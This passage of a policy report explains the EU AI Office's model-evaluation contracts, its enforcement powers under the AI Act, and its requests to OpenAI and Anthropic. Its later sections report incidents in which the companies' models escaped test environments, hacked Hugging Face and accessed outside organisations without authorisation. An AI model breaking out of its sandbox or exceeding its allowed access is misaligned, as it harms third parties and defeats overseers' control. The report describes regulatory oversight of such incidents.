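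In those five lots, contractors hold workshops with the Office, work out how harm could happen, and propose thresholds. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, specifies that they also build tests only the Commission can see. Private tests are valuable because a company can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean very little.

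Two of the contractors announced their work in February 2026. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). They will try to break models' safeguards, measure how much a model helps someone with bad intentions, and brief the Commission regularly on new developments. FAR.AI will also help test models for harmful manipulation. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the sociotechnical lot, according to *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

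The €9 million budget is small for this work. Spread evenly over six lots and three years, it comes to €500,000 per lot per year. The Commission estimates that a single training run at the systemic-risk threshold costs tens of millions. The contracts can give the Office good tests and access to specialists, but they can't pay for a thorough check of every important model, so the Office needs the companies' own evaluators to be reliable.

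The Code requires outside evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing and good information security, and not to depend on the company financially or be under its control. It is less clear how much paid work an evaluator can do for one company before it becomes financially dependent. Few people can do this work, so companies and the Office may hire the same organisations.

Shortly before enforcement began, the Office was still working out what qualifications evaluators should have and how independent they should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on these questions, tentatively scheduled for 15 July. It also mentions a Network of Evaluators, whose members joined by giving their consent at one of two earlier workshops, so membership doesn't certify an evaluator's quality.

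Companies also have to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This could be one of the more useful parts of the Code because it doesn't rely on companies choosing and paying their own evaluators.

### The international network

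The Office represents the EU in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that develop ways to test advanced AI. The group was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, according to Lawfare.

The members also run tests together. The Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents in the third joint exercise, which accompanied a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Agents are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, which makes them harder to test than a chatbot that answers a single question. The Office therefore had some practical experience of testing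 a year before it could demand access to a model.

Since August 2026, the Office has had the legal power to compel providers to cooperate. Institutes such as Britain's test companies' models by agreement, so a company can refuse or set conditions on what they test. But a company may speak more freely to scientists who can't fine it, and could become more guarded with the Office now that its answers might be used in a case against it.

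Membership helps with both problems. The Office can learn from institutes that work more closely with developers, and other members can benefit if its rules lead companies to document their tests consistently. However, the Office can share methods more easily than results, because it must protect companies' confidential information.

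## How the Office uses its enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to make a model provider answer questions, open its model to testing, reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a provider that refuses. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

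The Act sets out the powers in a few short articles. Most of the practical detail is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves.

### Requests for information

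According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation a provider already has to keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission doesn't need to suspect an infringement. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for a false answer. The Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

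A provider must answer the Office's requests about its model, and it risks a fine if it ignores one or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Companies can, however, ignore a "simple request" about an AI system. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview companies' staff and has launched a tool that lets whistleblowers report confidentially. Article 91 doesn't mention interviews, so it is unclear whether an employee would have to take part in one.

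### Testing a model

The Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on either of the two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 92* page:

- the information it has gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance
- it wants to investigate the EU-level risks of a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert

The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model. The procedural rules go much further, allowing the Commission to demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the tests. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers are asking. This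 protects the private tests that the Office's contractors are building.

When the Commission requests access, it must give reasons and specify the kind of access and the deadline. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert who isn't independent or qualified. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel as experts without a call for applicants.

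Stan wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act doesn't clearly say so, and lawyers disagree about how much pre-release work it covers. By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission can require "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, or Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall the model.

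The Commission can order risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so worrying documents alone aren't enough. Article 93 sets no such condition for ordering a withdrawal. Read literally, this makes the harsher measure easier to order, although a court would probably ask why the Commission hadn't tried a milder one.

In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

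A provider of a model with systemic risk can also avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and end the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding against them. Such commitments could produce safety improvements much faster than a long lawsuit would. But other companies would learn less about what the law requires, because the Commission wouldn't have to decide whether anyone had broken it.

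### Fines and the right to reply

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access to a model, or doesn't carry out a required measure. The maximum fine for any of these is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

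maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). Above that, the percentage sets the limit.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for a small company. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15%. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts the 3% maximum at more than €9 billion. The actual fine has to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

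Lawfare also mistakenly gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that fail to comply with information requests or deny access to a model. Article 101 has no lower tier, and those figures probably come from Article 99, which applies them to misleading information given to national authorities. Under Article 101, a provider can be fined as much for withholding a damaging document as for the infringement it was trying to hide.

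Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

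The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. A request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court, so the Commission can request information now and decide much later whether to bring a case.

### What changed in August: the Mythos example

Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, raised concerns in the spring of 2026, when the Office could not yet compel anyone. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that advanced AI can create the means to exploit such flaws "in just minutes or hours".

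Model providers' duties already applied, so the Commission could ask Anthropic how it had assessed the risks and ask to test the model, but Anthropic could refuse without facing a fine. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The offer was useful, but Anthropic chose whether to make it and to whom.

In August 2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on alerts from the Scientific Panel to investigate possible violations until its own powers began a year later. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

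If the same thing happened now, the Office could demand Anthropic's test results and then, if necessary, the model itself. Anthropic could still argue that the Act doesn't apply. That argument would be strongest for a model offered only to selected customers outside the EU.

### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 to request information from companies within 24 days of the start of enforcement. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some accounts date the news to 1 September because the Commission confirmed the number to reporters that day, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

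Companies received two sets of questions, which early reports treated as a single questionnaire about safety and copyright. More than 30 companies received questions on copyright and transparency, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. Only some providers of the most advanced models received questions on security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported from a speech by Virkkunen on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

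The Commission didn't name the companies, but they outnumbered the signatories of the Code of Practice, so some had not signed it. Because so many companies received the same basic questions, receiving them implied no particular suspicion. Lawfare had suggested in May that early requests to all signatories would establish a routine baseline for supervision, and the Commission sent its requests to more companies than that.

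### The OpenAI and Anthropic case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

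The dates of the requests are a little unclear. Virkkunen confirmed on the same day, in Dublin, that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she didn't name any companies. The August questions to providers of the most advanced models covered the same topics, so she may have been describing that earlier round. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October, which fits with the Scientific Panel contributing questions after its meeting on 9 October. The Office most likely sent general questions in August, then more specific ones to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

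Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The October headlines about an "investigation" were right in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The procedural rules let it ask more questions or test a model before doing so. Opening proceedings would mean that it was considering a fine.

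### Does the Act cover testing?

The companies' best defence is that the incidents happened during research. The Act has two research exemptions, both in Article 2. Paragraph 6 covers models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so it is unlikely to cover a company preparing its next product. Paragraph 8 is more of a problem for the Commission. Under it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

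Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to such testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official, speaking to Euronews on condition of anonymity, said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

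The comparison explains why people might want the law to apply, but the text offers little support for the official's reading. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and Hugging Face was hacked, not supplied with a model. Paragraph 8, as reproduced on the website of the data protection consultancy DATUREX, has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't fit an accident very well.

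A better argument starts from the models these companies already sell. The companies' duties under Article 55 extend to systemic risks "from the development" of a model. On this view, the Office is checking whether a provider with existing duties managed its risks properly, not regulating the test itself, and the escape is evidence that the provider didn't. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

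The companies could also argue that an unreleased model, however dangerous, might not count as a model with systemic risk, because the definition in SpringLex's text excludes research models "before they are placed on the market". But if that exclusion covers every unreleased model, it is hard to see why Article 55 mentions "development".

Whether the exemption applies could depend on which models escaped. The exemption for product-oriented research lasts only until the product's release, according to the Act's recital 25, so it doesn't cover tests of a model that was already on sale in the EU. Some legal scholars also argue that a company puts a model into service when its own staff start using it for ordinary work, even if no customer has access. Once a company sells a model that has escaped during testing, the Office can ask what the company learned from the escape and why it considered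 the model safe to release.

The Commission's requests for information look defensible, but its position would be weaker if it imposed a fine. Article 91 covers any information needed to assess compliance, and both companies had released models whose compliance the Office could assess. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to identify the duty each company broke. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission's broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

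### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest precedent. The act's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. It later opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare.

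Four months after gaining its powers over model providers, the Commission was moving about as fast as it had in the X case. Opening a case in December 2026 would match that timetable, and opening one in January would be only slightly slower. The Commission looks slower if the count starts in August 2025, when model providers' duties began, since the Office had already had a year of dialogues with the companies. However, Lawfare notes that the team behind the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

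A case can take years to finish, even if the Office opens it quickly. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would reach a fine around the end of 2028, long after both companies had replaced the models involved. Binding commitments or interim measures could have an effect much sooner.
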